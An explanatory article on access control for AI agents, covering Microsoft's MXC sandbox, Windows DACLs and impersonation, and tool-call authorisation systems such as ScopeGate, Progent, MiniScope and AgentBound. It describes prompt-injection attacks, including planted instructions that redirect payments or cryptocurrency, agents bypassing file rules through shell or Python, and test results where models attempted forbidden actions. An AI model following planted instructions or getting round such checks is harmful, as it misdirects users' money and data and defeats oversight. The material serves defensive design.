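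Next, MXC creates the process in a suspended state, with a fresh set of environment variables. Developers often keep passwords and keys in these variables, and the fresh set prevents the contained program from inheriting them. MXC can also limit use of the clipboard and the desktop, which file DACLs don't cover. It lets the process run only after applying these limits.

For the file rules, the code has three methods and picks the strongest one the machine supports:

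- A new Windows function takes the whole policy and sets up the container itself.
- A Windows component called the Brokered File System controls the container's file access and keeps its own record of the permitted paths. The standard build in June left this method out.
- MXC edits the DACLs on the user's own files.

### Entries that have to come off again

The last of these methods is a fallback, and it uses NT access lists very directly. For each path in the policy, MXC reads the existing DACL, adds an entry for the container's SID and writes the list back. Holmwood found that a read-write path gets the rights to read, write, execute and delete, while a read-only path gets only reading and executing. After MXC has prepared summary.docx for Reporter, the list might look like this:

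1. Allow Reporter's container read, write, execute and delete
2. Allow Alice full control
3. Allow Bob read and write

Neither set of rights includes WRITE_DAC, so Reporter can't go on to change the list.

Reporter may need the file for thirty seconds, but an access control entry stays until somebody removes it. MXC therefore records each entry it adds and removes the entries when the container finishes. It tries to remove them even if the program crashes or the user interrupts it with Ctrl-C. If the machine loses power, MXC looks for leftover entries the next time it starts.

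This is sensible, but it works only if MXC runs again with its records intact. If someone uninstalls the agent after a crash, for instance, the entry could remain on summary.docx indefinitely. Most programs couldn't use the entry, because it allows access to only one container SID. But a later container with the same name would have that SID and could use the entry, even if that container's policy didn't mention the file.

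A leftover allow entry on a file could also undermine a later attempt to keep the agent out. Windows would check that entry before a new deny entry inherited from the folder, so Reporter would still have access to the file.

The fallback also requires WRITE_DAC, the right to change a file's access control list. Alice can read design.docx, but if she doesn't have WRITE_DAC on it, MXC can't add an entry for Reporter while running as her. Reporter then can't read the file, even though Alice wants it to.

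### Grants that spread through a folder

A grant on a folder can cover more than the developer meant. If Reporter has read and write access to C:\Office\Reports and somebody has left a file of passwords in a subfolder, Reporter can normally read that file too.

The developer needs a way to exclude the subfolder. In June, Microsoft wrote in the code's README that Windows did not yet support denied paths. According to a developer's public notes on the project, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, the October documentation described support for them. On machines with the new sandbox function, Windows enforces the denied paths itself. On other machines, MXC adds temporary deny entries to the files and must remove them later.

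The problem was more serious in session isolation, MXC's other main form of isolation on Windows. Like Polaris and the agent workspace, session isolation gives the agent a separate account. According to Holmwood, Windows creates a new user for the agent, shares the requested folders with that user, starts a session and runs the program, then stops the session and removes the user. Because the new account has its own SID, Windows by default keeps it out of Alice's profile folder, her personal registry settings and the secrets encrypted for her account.

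When MXC shares a folder through Windows, Windows adds an access control entry that every subfolder inherits. A developer who carelessly requested C:\ could give the agent access to most of the drive. The June code had what its programmers called an "emergency mitigation" for this. Before calling the sharing function, MXC dropped requests for the top folder of any drive, the Windows folder, the folder that holds all user profiles, and a few others.

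The filter compared paths as text, so it missed some ways of writing the same location. The programmers listed several in a comment, including old-style short names such as PROGRA~1, links that point to another folder, and network paths. They wrote that the proper fix belonged in Windows itself. The filter dropped requests silently, so a developer might discover the refusal only when the agent failed to open a file.

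Holmwood could not establish how much access the session account has beyond the shared folders, because that depended on a Windows component Microsoft had not yet released. It might be an ordinary account that can read everything open to Authenticated Users, possibly including the old contracts in the earlier example, or a more restricted one that may not be able to read the contracts.

A separate account has an advantage over the process container when clean-up fails. Windows does not give a deleted account's SID to a new account, so no later agent can use an entry left behind for a deleted agent user. If someone reuses a process container's name, the new container gets the same SID, and any leftover entries apply to it.

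A separate identity also makes the log clearer. Microsoft says that Windows attributes everything in an isolated session to the agent's own identity, which can be a local account or one in Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory. In a process container, the token still has Alice's user SID, so a log that records only the user would show her name. The October announcement in *Microsoft Execution Containers* said that Windows would "soon" make it possible to use Entra to tell agent activity from user activity.

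### How far to trust version 1.0

A correct list is useful only if the contained program can't bypass it. In its June README, Microsoft warned that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently".

At Microsoft, calling something a "security boundary" implies that the company will treat a way through it as a flaw to repair. When it introduced the agent workspace in 2025, Microsoft said that the workspace rested on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its usual criteria for security fixes. According to the warning on MXC, developers should not expect that commitment there yet.

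According to the notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, 2026, the day before it released version 1.0, without changing any of the isolation methods. In its release announcement, Microsoft calls MXC a "managed execution boundary" and says it is designed to stop forbidden operations regardless of what the model or its code does. This is a stronger position than Microsoft took in June, but it is not the same commitment Microsoft made for the workspace.

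The notes recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a defence against a determined attacker. GitHub, which uses MXC in its Copilot coding agent, likewise describes it as lighter-weight isolation without a virtual machine. In a Hacker News discussion of the release, one programmer said he had escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. Others distrusted the code because they thought it was largely machine-written, which is a reason to inspect it but doesn't show that it fails.

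In June, Microsoft cited research showing that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes, and proposed small virtual machines for riskier work. A virtual machine gives the agent a separate copy of the operating system and uses hardware support to isolate it from the host. These small virtual machines were still experimental in version 1.0. A process container already seems worthwhile for an agent that might overwrite the wrong spreadsheet, but a company would be safer using a full virtual machine or a separate computer for an agent that runs code from strangers.

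MXC also has an audit mode for developers who don't know which files a tool needs. It records what the tool accesses and turns the record into a policy, which is a practical way to find the fewest rights the tool needs. But audit mode turns off the sandbox for that run, so the README warns against using it with untrusted code. A recording of one task may also miss files that an agent needs for the next, since the model can take different steps each time.

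### The company's ceiling

So far, the agent's developer has written its policy, but a company may want to set its own limits. In November 2026, Microsoft described how to do this with Intune, its service for managing company computers, in *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*. An administrator sets the maximum access that an agent using MXC may receive. She can set each folder to deny, read-only or read-write, allow or block network access, and apply the policy to all known agents that use MXC or to a particular one.

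When an agent asks for a container, Windows compares the request with the ceiling. Settings rank from deny, the lowest, to read-write, the highest, and the request must not exceed the ceiling for any folder. If it does, Windows refuses the request and returns enough information for the agent to ask for less access.

Suppose the company lets Reporter write to Reports and read Payroll, but gives it no access to a Credentials folder. Reporter first requests write access to Payroll as well.

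| Folder | Ceiling | First request | Revised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | read-write | read-write | read-write |
| Payroll | read-only | read-write | read-only |
| Credentials | deny | none | none |
| Result | | refused | granted |

The revised request succeeds because it stays within the ceiling for all three folders. The container still can't give Reporter access that Alice lacks, so if Alice loses her right to read Payroll, Reporter can't read it for her either.

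A central access policy that kept Reporter from writing to payroll.xlsx would stop Alice too. The Intune limit applies to the container, so Alice can keep editing the file while Reporter can only read it. The administrator can also see all the limits in one policy.

In late November, the ceiling was still in private preview and limited to process isolation, according to Nair's (2026) setup guide, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. Microsoft said it initially covered agents that its Defender security software could identify, beginning with GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. More agents could already use MXC itself. In October, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) also listed OpenClaw, Replit and several others, with support for Anthropic's Claude Code still to come.

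A larger gap is that when an agent never requests a container, Windows has no request to compare with the ceiling. An agent that Alice starts in the ordinary way still runs with her full token. A separate Intune policy, in public preview, looks for unwanted software and can block the whole device from company resources until someone uninstalls the software. But Microsoft says that administrators can't yet select editor extensions, standalone executables or packages from npm, a common source of programming tools. An employee can easily use any of these to install an agent without asking anyone.

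## Treating tools, APIs and network addresses as objects with lists

Limits on folders don't help much when an agent sends an email or refunds a customer. For those jobs it calls a tool, which usually passes the request to an online service through an API, the service's interface for other programs. In the NT model, the tool becomes the object, permission to make a particular call becomes the right, and the agent becomes the principal. Each tool has its own access list, and the program that runs the tools checks the list before every call. Surapani and colleagues argue for a check at that moment because a broad credential issued when the agent starts can't reflect what the agent later tries to do.

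### Windows lists for operations

An access mask has only sixteen bits for rights specific to one kind of object. That is plenty for a file, but an online service can offer far more operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 247 in the workplace chat service Slack.

Microsoft faced a similar problem with Active Directory, the directory of users, groups and computers that it introduced with Windows 2000. Every user account is an object with a DACL. The standard rights cover reading and changing the account's details, but not special operations such as resetting its password. Microsoft's *5.1.3.2.1 Control Access Rights* explains that an access control entry for a special operation sets one particular bit in the mask and holds a long identifier for the operation in a separate field. Microsoft's *User-Force-Change-Password* gives the identifier for resetting a password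 as 00299570-246d-11d0-a768-00aa006e0529. Developers can define their own operations, and the size of the mask no longer limits the number.

According to Microsoft's *5.1.3.3.4 Checking Control Access Right-Based Access*, Windows checks the DACL much as it does for a file, and the first entry that matches both the caller and the requested operation determines whether access is granted. An entry with the special bit but no identifier applies to every special operation on the object.

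One of these rights, "Send As", is close to what an email agent needs. Microsoft's *Control access rights* explains that Exchange, Outlook or any other mail program can use this right to decide whether one user may send mail for another. Active Directory stores the entry, but the mail program has to make the check. A list on send_email would have the same weakness, because it would work only if the program that carries out the call checks it and the agent has no other way to send mail.

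### A mail tool and a payments tool

The office's mail tool could have this list, with readable names in place of the identifiers:

1. Deny Contractor Agents send_email
2. Allow Reporter send_email
3. Allow Office Agents search_email

And its payments tool could have this one:

1. Deny Reporter issue_refund
2. Allow Finance Agents every operation

If Reporter belongs to Finance Agents, it can look up payments and create invoices but can't issue refunds. The second entry is risky because it covers operations that don't exist yet. If the supplier later added update_payout_account, which changes the bank account that receives the company's income, Reporter could use it immediately. Allowing each operation by name would be safer, but the administrator would then have to revise the list whenever the tool changed.

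Suppose she adds an entry that allows a support agent to call issue_refund. The list controls who may issue a refund, but not who receives the money or how much, so an agent that can refund £20 to a customer can also refund £20,000 to a stranger. The most important choices in a tool call are often in the argument values, which the list doesn't cover. Files have less of this problem because each file has its own list, so the choice of file determines which rules apply.

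She could ask the developers for a narrower tool, such as one that refunds at most £50 and only to the card used for the payment. This is often the best answer, but it puts the rule in the tool's code instead of its access list.

Windows itself checks values in a few cases. Active Directory has "validated writes", one of which lets a user add her own account to a group or remove it, but not anyone else's. Microsoft lists only three in the Windows 2000 directory and explains that applications can't add more because the checks are part of the system's code.

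Later versions of Windows also support conditional entries. An administrator can write an entry that lets people read a file only if their department matches the department recorded on the file:

```
@User.Department == @Resource.Department
```

These conditions can use facts about the user, the computer and the object. The amount of a refund is none of these, so the standard file check can't examine it. A developer who uses Windows' authorisation library can supply a function to evaluate special entries, which could include checking the amount. But the developer would have to write the rule and make sure the tool called the check.

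### What agent software checks by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) investigated whether common agent software, without additions by the developer, would refuse a tool call because of its argument values. The audit covered LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic used fixed versions of the public source code to trace what happens after the model produces a tool call.

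All three packages let a developer choose which tools the model can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", but "tool exposure" is clearer because "capability" has a different meaning in access control. By default, none of the packages checks whether the argument values in a call are authorised.

LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They may check the form of the arguments, which would catch text in place of an amount but not a valid account number that belongs to a thief. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and a developer can also restrict the toolkit's API key. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or web address the model supplies.

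A developer who connects a refund tool and relies on the defaults lets the model's output determine where the money goes. Developers can add human approval to LangChain and LlamaIndex, however, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't allege a formal vulnerability in any of the packages. The audit also left out Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

Models can make that decision badly. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the fifteen flagship models in 19%. The test environment blocked any real harm.

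### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a remedy called ScopeGate, a program that checks each call between the model and the tool. It follows these steps:

```
if the tool is not in the policy: REFUSE

for each argument that has a list of permitted values:
    if the value is not on the list: REFUSE

if the tool moves money:
    if the amount is not a finite number
    between 0 and the ceiling: REFUSE

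if the tool needs an idempotency key and there is none: REFUSE

otherwise: ALLOW
if any step causes an error: REFUSE
```

An idempotency key is a unique label for a request. If the same request arrives twice, the payment service can recognise the label and avoid paying again.

In one demonstration, a tool could change the account that receives a merchant's income, and the policy permitted only acct_MERCHANT_001. Mellafe Zuvic supplied a call that named an attacker's account. LangChain ran the tool and changed the account in a mock payment system. With ScopeGate added, the permitted-values check rejected the same call.

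The policy has to come from people and systems that the model can't influence. Otherwise, a planted instruction could change both the call and the rule for checking it. Mellafe Zuvic excludes model output even from policies drafted in advance.

| Test | Number of calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks | 48 | none allowed |
| Attacks by a model that saw the reasons for refusals | 29 | none allowed |
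| Ordinary requests | 10 | none refused |

The prepared attacks included lookalike characters, altered tool names and strange amounts. One exposed a bug in an early version of ScopeGate, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. That version allowed NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

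These results are encouraging but limited. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the 48 attacks. The attacking model had 40 attempts, of which nine were malformed and two harmless, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Ten ordinary requests are also too few to measure reliably how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse one. A program that wrongly refused a quarter of ordinary requests would still have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row.

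The published steps also can't enforce some rules. ScopeGate checks each argument separately, so it can't require a refund to go to the customer who made the payment. The ceiling applies to each call, so an agent could issue many refunds just below it. No step checks whether the agent is working for Alice or Bob, so a company that wanted different limits for them would need two policies and a reliable way to choose between them.

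### Shells and browsers

Some tools are so general that a list of permitted tools barely restricts the agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent with four built-in tools. Three of them, for reading, writing and editing files, take a file path as a separate argument, so a program can easily compare the path with a rule. The fourth, bash, takes a single piece of text and runs it as a command.

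If the administrator blocks the reading tool from payroll.xlsx but allows bash, the agent can read the file with a shell command. If she also forbids the usual commands for reading files but allows Python, the agent can write a short program to read the file or do nearly anything else.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which it considers practically the same as allowing any command.

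The NT list protects a local file better than a list on the tool does, because Windows checks the DACL on payroll.xlsx whether the request comes from a reading tool, a shell or a Python program. An administrator who wants to protect a file should therefore set the limit on the file. She can't protect a remote service this way from her own machine. If the agent has a shell that can reach the payments service, and it finds a valid key, it can request a refund without calling issue_refund.

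Browser tools have a different problem because their arguments may be just the position of a click on the screen, and the same click could cancel an order on one page and pay for it on another. The website may accept the click as Alice's because she has already signed in. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) excludes agents that work through graphical interfaces from its system for checking tool calls. It suggests that a future version might confine clicks to one region of the screen, but the cancel and pay buttons could both be in that region.

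### What a list of network hosts can control

An administrator can also treat a network host, such as api.example.com, as an object and list the programs that may connect to it. MXC's network rules are a basic form of this. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) develops a more detailed version for MCP servers, the programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol. Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all the user's rights.

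Each server under AgentBound has a manifest, a file that declares the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves particular folders and hosts. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, which blocks everything else. It looks up the internet addresses of the approved hosts and sets a firewall to allow only those addresses. The server could therefore also reach an unapproved site that shares an address with an approved one.

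The researchers tested AgentBound with malicious servers. One posed as a Google Maps tool but secretly sent its requests to another machine. AgentBound blocked those requests because that machine's address wasn't on the list. Another server provided the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an attacker's wallet. AgentBound couldn't stop this attack because the transfer still went through a permitted service and only the destination wallet had changed.

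AgentBound added little delay. On a Mac, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to common operations such as reading a file. Across the machines tested, starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer. This kind of containment seems worth having for almost any local tool, even though it doesn't check the contents of permitted requests.

The contents of a request matter even when every host on the list is reputable. A programmer's agent may need to upload code to GitHub, where the company keeps its private projects. GitHub also hosts public projects, so the agent could publish the company's code without contacting an unlisted host. Anthropic encountered this problem, and its automatic checker now looks at whether the destination project is public, private or trusted, which a firewall that compares only internet addresses can't determine.

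### Rules about argument values

Progent extends the access list to the arguments of a call. An administrator could write rules like these, in simplified form:

```
forbid  send_email    when to = press@example.com
allow   send_email    when to ends with @example.com
allow   issue_refund  when amount is from 0 to 50
```

The agent can email Bob at his company address but not the press office. It can't email an outsider either, because Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent also moves the forbid rules to the top before each check, so the administrator can't weaken them by misordering the rules, as she can with a Windows DACL.

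Shi and colleagues have a language model draft a policy from each user request, because they don't expect people to write a new one for every task. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy that includes reading email and posting to Slack. Once the user's Slack name, alice, is available, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to her.

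Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare each new policy with the old one. The test is whether

```
calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy
```

The symbol means that every call in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If this is true, the change can only remove rights, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, as 6% of updates did in the researchers' tests.

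Shi's team tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. These figures came from a setting that approved every policy expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

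The policy drafted before the agent had read anything reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% by itself, so later updates contributed much less. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the legitimate ones.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on policies that people may write incorrectly, and hostile text in a tool's results might lead the model to loosen a policy. The current version of Progent addresses the second problem by requiring approval to loosen a policy, but this helps only if somebody reads the requests carefully.

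Argument rules work best for values that a program can easily compare, such as a recipient or an amount. They work less well for the text of an email, since a policy that allows any text in an email to Bob also allows the agent to send him the payroll.

### Choosing permissions for online accounts

Many online services already group the operations they offer to other programs. They use OAuth, a standard that lets Alice connect a program to her account without giving it her password. She consents to one or more scopes, each of which permits a set of operations, such as reading calendar events or changing them.

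MiniScope looks for the smallest set of scopes that an agent needs. The agent submits a plan of the calls it expects to make, and a solver chooses scopes as follows:

```
minimise:  total operations permitted by the chosen scopes
require:   each planned call is in at least one chosen scope
```

Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope X permits three operations, including the first call, and scope Y permits two, including the second. Scope Z permits four operations, including both calls. Picking the smallest scope for each call separately would give X and Y, which permit a total of five operations. The solver would choose Z, which permits four. Such choices are common, since programs can reach 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations through more than one branch of its permissions.

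MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have. It keeps her credentials away from the agent and checks each call against what she has approved. Zhu and colleagues found that this increased running time by 1–6%. When they had language models choose the scopes, the commercial models matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time and the open models only 20–34%. When the models were wrong, they often chose scopes that allowed too much access.

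Companies also requested more permissions than their tools needed. In 2025, ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested scopes that covered 50 operations, although its tools needed only 32. OpenAI advertised its Google connections as read-only, but the scopes allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails and calendar events. Zhu's team found six connections with excessive permissions, four in ChatGPT and two in Claude.

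But the number of operations is only a rough measure of risk. A scope that permits one destructive operation counts as smaller than one that permits ten harmless operations. The count also doesn't reflect how much data each operation can reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only public events permits more operations than the general scope for reading events, so MiniScope treats it as broader. Zhu's team notes that developers can substitute another measure, but somebody would have to decide how dangerous each operation is.

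There may be no single smallest set of scopes for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. One set of scopes might let an agent read every calendar, and another might let it edit a few events. If both are enough for the task and neither contains the other, "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant.

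MiniScope also doesn't check arguments. If Alice approves a scope for sending email, the agent can write to anyone. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because they feared people would approve more detailed requests without reading them.

### Who writes the rules

Bühler and colleagues used a language model to draft manifests for 296 popular MCP servers from their code, then sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers, who know what their tools need. They report that 80.9% were correct, but most developers never replied, and the figure works out at 17 of the 21 who gave a verdict. A manual check of 48 servers provides firmer evidence. The drafts agreed with a researcher's own manifests on 787 of 816 decisions, and most of the errors were omissions. Someone is likely to notice an omission because it usually stops a tool from working, whereas unnecessary access doesn't and can go unnoticed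 for years.

A developer can't know which suppliers Alice's company pays or how large a refund it allows. An administrator can find out, but she has to keep the lists up to date, and an agent under ScopeGate can't pay a new supplier until she adds the account. Progent lets her set permanent company-wide rules that policies for individual tasks can't override. This division of labour seems sensible, because setting a few firm limits takes less work than writing a complete policy for every job.

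A model can also turn a person's plain-language instructions into rules. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to work on a project's folders but stay out of the financial ones. The model finds the relevant folders and drafts formal rules, which the user corrects and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so the agent can't get around them by arguing.

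The translation is the weak point because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places, and the user may miss a mistake in a long list of rules. South and colleagues left the accuracy of the translation to future work. Their method conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in policies, which seems too strict for this case. If the model receives only the user's request and a trusted list of folders, an outsider has little chance to influence the draft. The danger is greater when a model revises the rules after reading incoming email.

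The remaining option is to ask the user about each call as it comes up. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and estimated that MiniScope would interrupt users on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the users were. Both the requests and the users were artificial, so real rates could differ.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

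The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic checker. Still, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it weakens any system that relies on frequent approval. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they may pay more attention when they can see the whole job.

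Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a model to judge each call. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. It also ignores users' broad rules, such as those that allow any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the checker. Unlike an access list, it gives no guarantee about any particular call. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

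## Acting for one other person

When Bob asks the office agent to open a file, Bob and the agent may have different rights to it. Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents, in services that many users shared. Windows NT has a solution that works fairly well, provided programmers remember to use it in their services.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and the compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

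Users could tell the compiler to save debugging output in a file of their choice, and one user chose BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

| Request | Rights the system checked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start the compiler | the user's | yes |
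| Write statistics to STAT | the compiler's | yes |
| Write debugging output to BILL | the compiler's | yes |

Each answer was correct under the rules Tymshare had set. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the system didn't check his rights, because the request came from the compiler.

Replacing the compiler's broad licence with an ACL on each file would protect the billing records but not the statistics. The compiler would get no entry on BILL, but it needs one on STAT, so a user could name STAT as the output file and destroy the statistics. In the version that UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* presents to students, the compiler has to update the billing file itself, so it needs an entry on BILL too.

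The compiler could also inspect the file name and reject anything in SYSX. Hardy objects that some users may have a legitimate reason to send output there. If the compiler rejected only certain names, its programmers would have to revise the check whenever somebody added a sensitive file.

In his diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It should use its own authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one to use. He calls such a program a confused deputy. His preferred remedy was to have the user supply a capability for the output file instead of its name.

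### The same mistake in an agent

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, an agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a signed-in user and

```
(user, target)  ∉ R        the user may not access the target
(agent, target) ∈ R        the agent may
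```

In their example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the HR database, but the agent has access for its administrative work and runs the query. Bob's request for the average salary in Finance has the same form. He doesn't have to be trying to trick anyone, and there is no planted text, so a prompt injection filter would find nothing.

Taken literally, the condition also covers the compiler's statistics. The user can't write to STAT, but the compiler can, and it does so because the user ran it. This write is harmless because the compiler's own code chose STAT, whereas the user chose BILL. A workable rule for agents must therefore depend on who picked the target as well as who has access to it.

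Companies can create confused deputies without giving an agent its own account. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building workplace agents, an agent's maker can let it connect to data with her credentials. If Alice builds a payroll helper this way and shares it with Bob, the agent uses her rights to read payroll.xlsx when it answers his questions. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, retells the compiler story in nearly these terms, with a service that runs under one person's identity and takes file names from another.

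In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned about help-desk agents that employees share with a whole organisation, and said that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates one. That July, it listed two controls as in development. One would block agents from using their makers' credentials, and the other would stop people from sharing agents that rely on those credentials.

### How a Windows service acts as its client

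Tymshare modified its system so that the compiler could "switch hats", using either its own authority or the user's for each request. Windows NT has a more general version of this, called impersonation.

A Windows service usually runs under its own account, and its process has a token for that account. When a client connects, according to Microsoft's *Impersonation*, the service assigns the work to a thread, which is one line of execution within the process, and attaches the client's token to that thread. Windows then checks the thread's requests against the client's rights. When the work is done, the thread reverts to the service's token.

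A compiler written this way would run roughly as follows:

```
result = impersonate(client)
if result == FAILED: refuse the request

open the output file the client named     (checked as the client)
write the debugging output and close the file

revert()

open STAT                                 (checked as the compiler)
write the statistics and close the file
```

If the client names BILL or STAT, Windows refuses to open the file, because the client has no right to write to it. The compiler can still record its statistics after it reverts to its own identity.

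Impersonation can expand a service's access as well as restrict it. An agent whose account has no entry on payroll.xlsx can read the file while it impersonates Alice. Any file it creates in that state normally belongs to her.

The client's software can limit how far a service may go by choosing one of four levels, which Microsoft's *SECURITY_IMPERSONATION_LEVEL enumeration (winnt.h)* defines.

| Level | Learn who the client is | Act as the client on the service's computer | Act as the client on other computers |
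|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | no | no | no |
| Identification | yes | no | no |
| Impersonation | yes | yes | no |
| Delegation | yes | yes | yes |

Identification suits a service that protects its own objects, such as the tables in a database. The service can look up the client's SID and make its own access decision without acting as her. A program that keeps access lists for an agent's tools could work this way.

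The third row has an exception. A service on the same computer as the client can also reach network resources as the client. An agent service on Alice's own machine might therefore open her files on the company's server without the Delegation level.

Programmers also choose the level, and Alice never sees it. Microsoft's *Impersonation Levels (Authorization)* adds that when the service is on another computer, Windows ignores the level the client requested for the connection and uses a setting on the service's account instead. If an administrator has enabled that account for delegation, the service gets the Delegation level even if the client asked for Identification.

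### Services that impersonate badly

The call that starts impersonation can fail, and the thread then keeps the service's own token. Howard (2003), in *Impersonation Issues*, gives the example of a service running as Local System, which has administrator rights. A user called Blake connects and sends data for a file with this list:

1. Allow Administrators full control
2. Allow Users to read

Blake can only read the file, so a thread impersonating him can't write to it. But if the impersonation call fails and the programmer didn't check the result, the thread opens the file as Local System, Windows finds the Administrators entry, and the service writes Blake's data. The same thing happens if the programmer forgets the call. Checking for failure and stopping takes one line, but programmers left it out often enough for Howard to use the mistake as a puzzle for his readers. An agent's developer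 should make the agent refuse Bob's request if the switch to his identity fails.

If a service's thread impersonates Bob and starts a new program with the ordinary Windows function, the program gets the service's token instead of Bob's. An agent service could therefore open files as Bob but run shell commands for him with its own rights. To prevent this, the developer has to give the new program Bob's token explicitly.

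A client can also have more power than the service. Howard describes an attacker who installs a program that accepts connections and then persuades an administrator to connect. The program impersonates the administrator and gains her rights over the machine. Windows Server 2003 introduced a privilege to prevent this. A program that lacks the privilege and tries to impersonate a more powerful user generally gets only an Identification token, which lets it learn who she is but not act as her.

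Administrators and the standard service accounts have the privilege by default, so requiring it doesn't restrain a service that an attacker has already taken over. It also doesn't help when a legitimate agent reads a planted instruction while impersonating an administrator, because the agent can use her rights for as long as the impersonation lasts. The program around the model should therefore switch identities for one tool call at a time and never offer the switch to the model as a tool.

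### Reaching a second computer

The office agent may run on one server while payroll.xlsx sits on another. To open the file as Alice, the agent must prove to the file server that it is allowed to act for her. Windows networks do this with Kerberos, a protocol in which a central service issues tickets. Each service ticket proves a user's identity to one service. Microsoft has introduced three ways for a service to obtain tickets in a user's name.

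| | Unconstrained | Constrained | Resource-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced in | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Windows Server 2012 |
| Where the agent can act as Alice | any service that accepts her tickets | services listed on the agent's account | services that list the agent |
| Who decides | domain administrator | domain administrator | administrator of the target service |

Under unconstrained delegation, Alice's computer sends the agent a ticket it can use to get more tickets. The agent can then connect to the mail server, the payroll system or anything else as Alice. According to Microsoft's *Client Impersonation*, the server receiving these requests can't distinguish them from her own. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* says this was too risky for companies to enable, because administrators couldn't exclude servers they didn't trust. In 2019, Microsoft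 turned off unconstrained delegation by default between separately administered networks, and its *Updates to TGT delegation across incoming trusts in Windows Server* calls the previous default unsafe.

With constrained delegation, the agent's account lists the services it can reach on users' behalf. If the list contains only the file server, the central service won't issue the agent a ticket for the mail server in Alice's name. But the people who run the file server don't control that list, and Microsoft acknowledges that they had no way to know which services could reach theirs on users' behalf.

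Resource-based delegation lets the owners of a resource, such as a file server, decide which services may act for users there. The file server's account has a list of these services, which Windows stores as a security descriptor, according to the IT news site Petri. It is an ordinary NT access list in which the object is the file server, the principal is the agent and the right is to act for other people.

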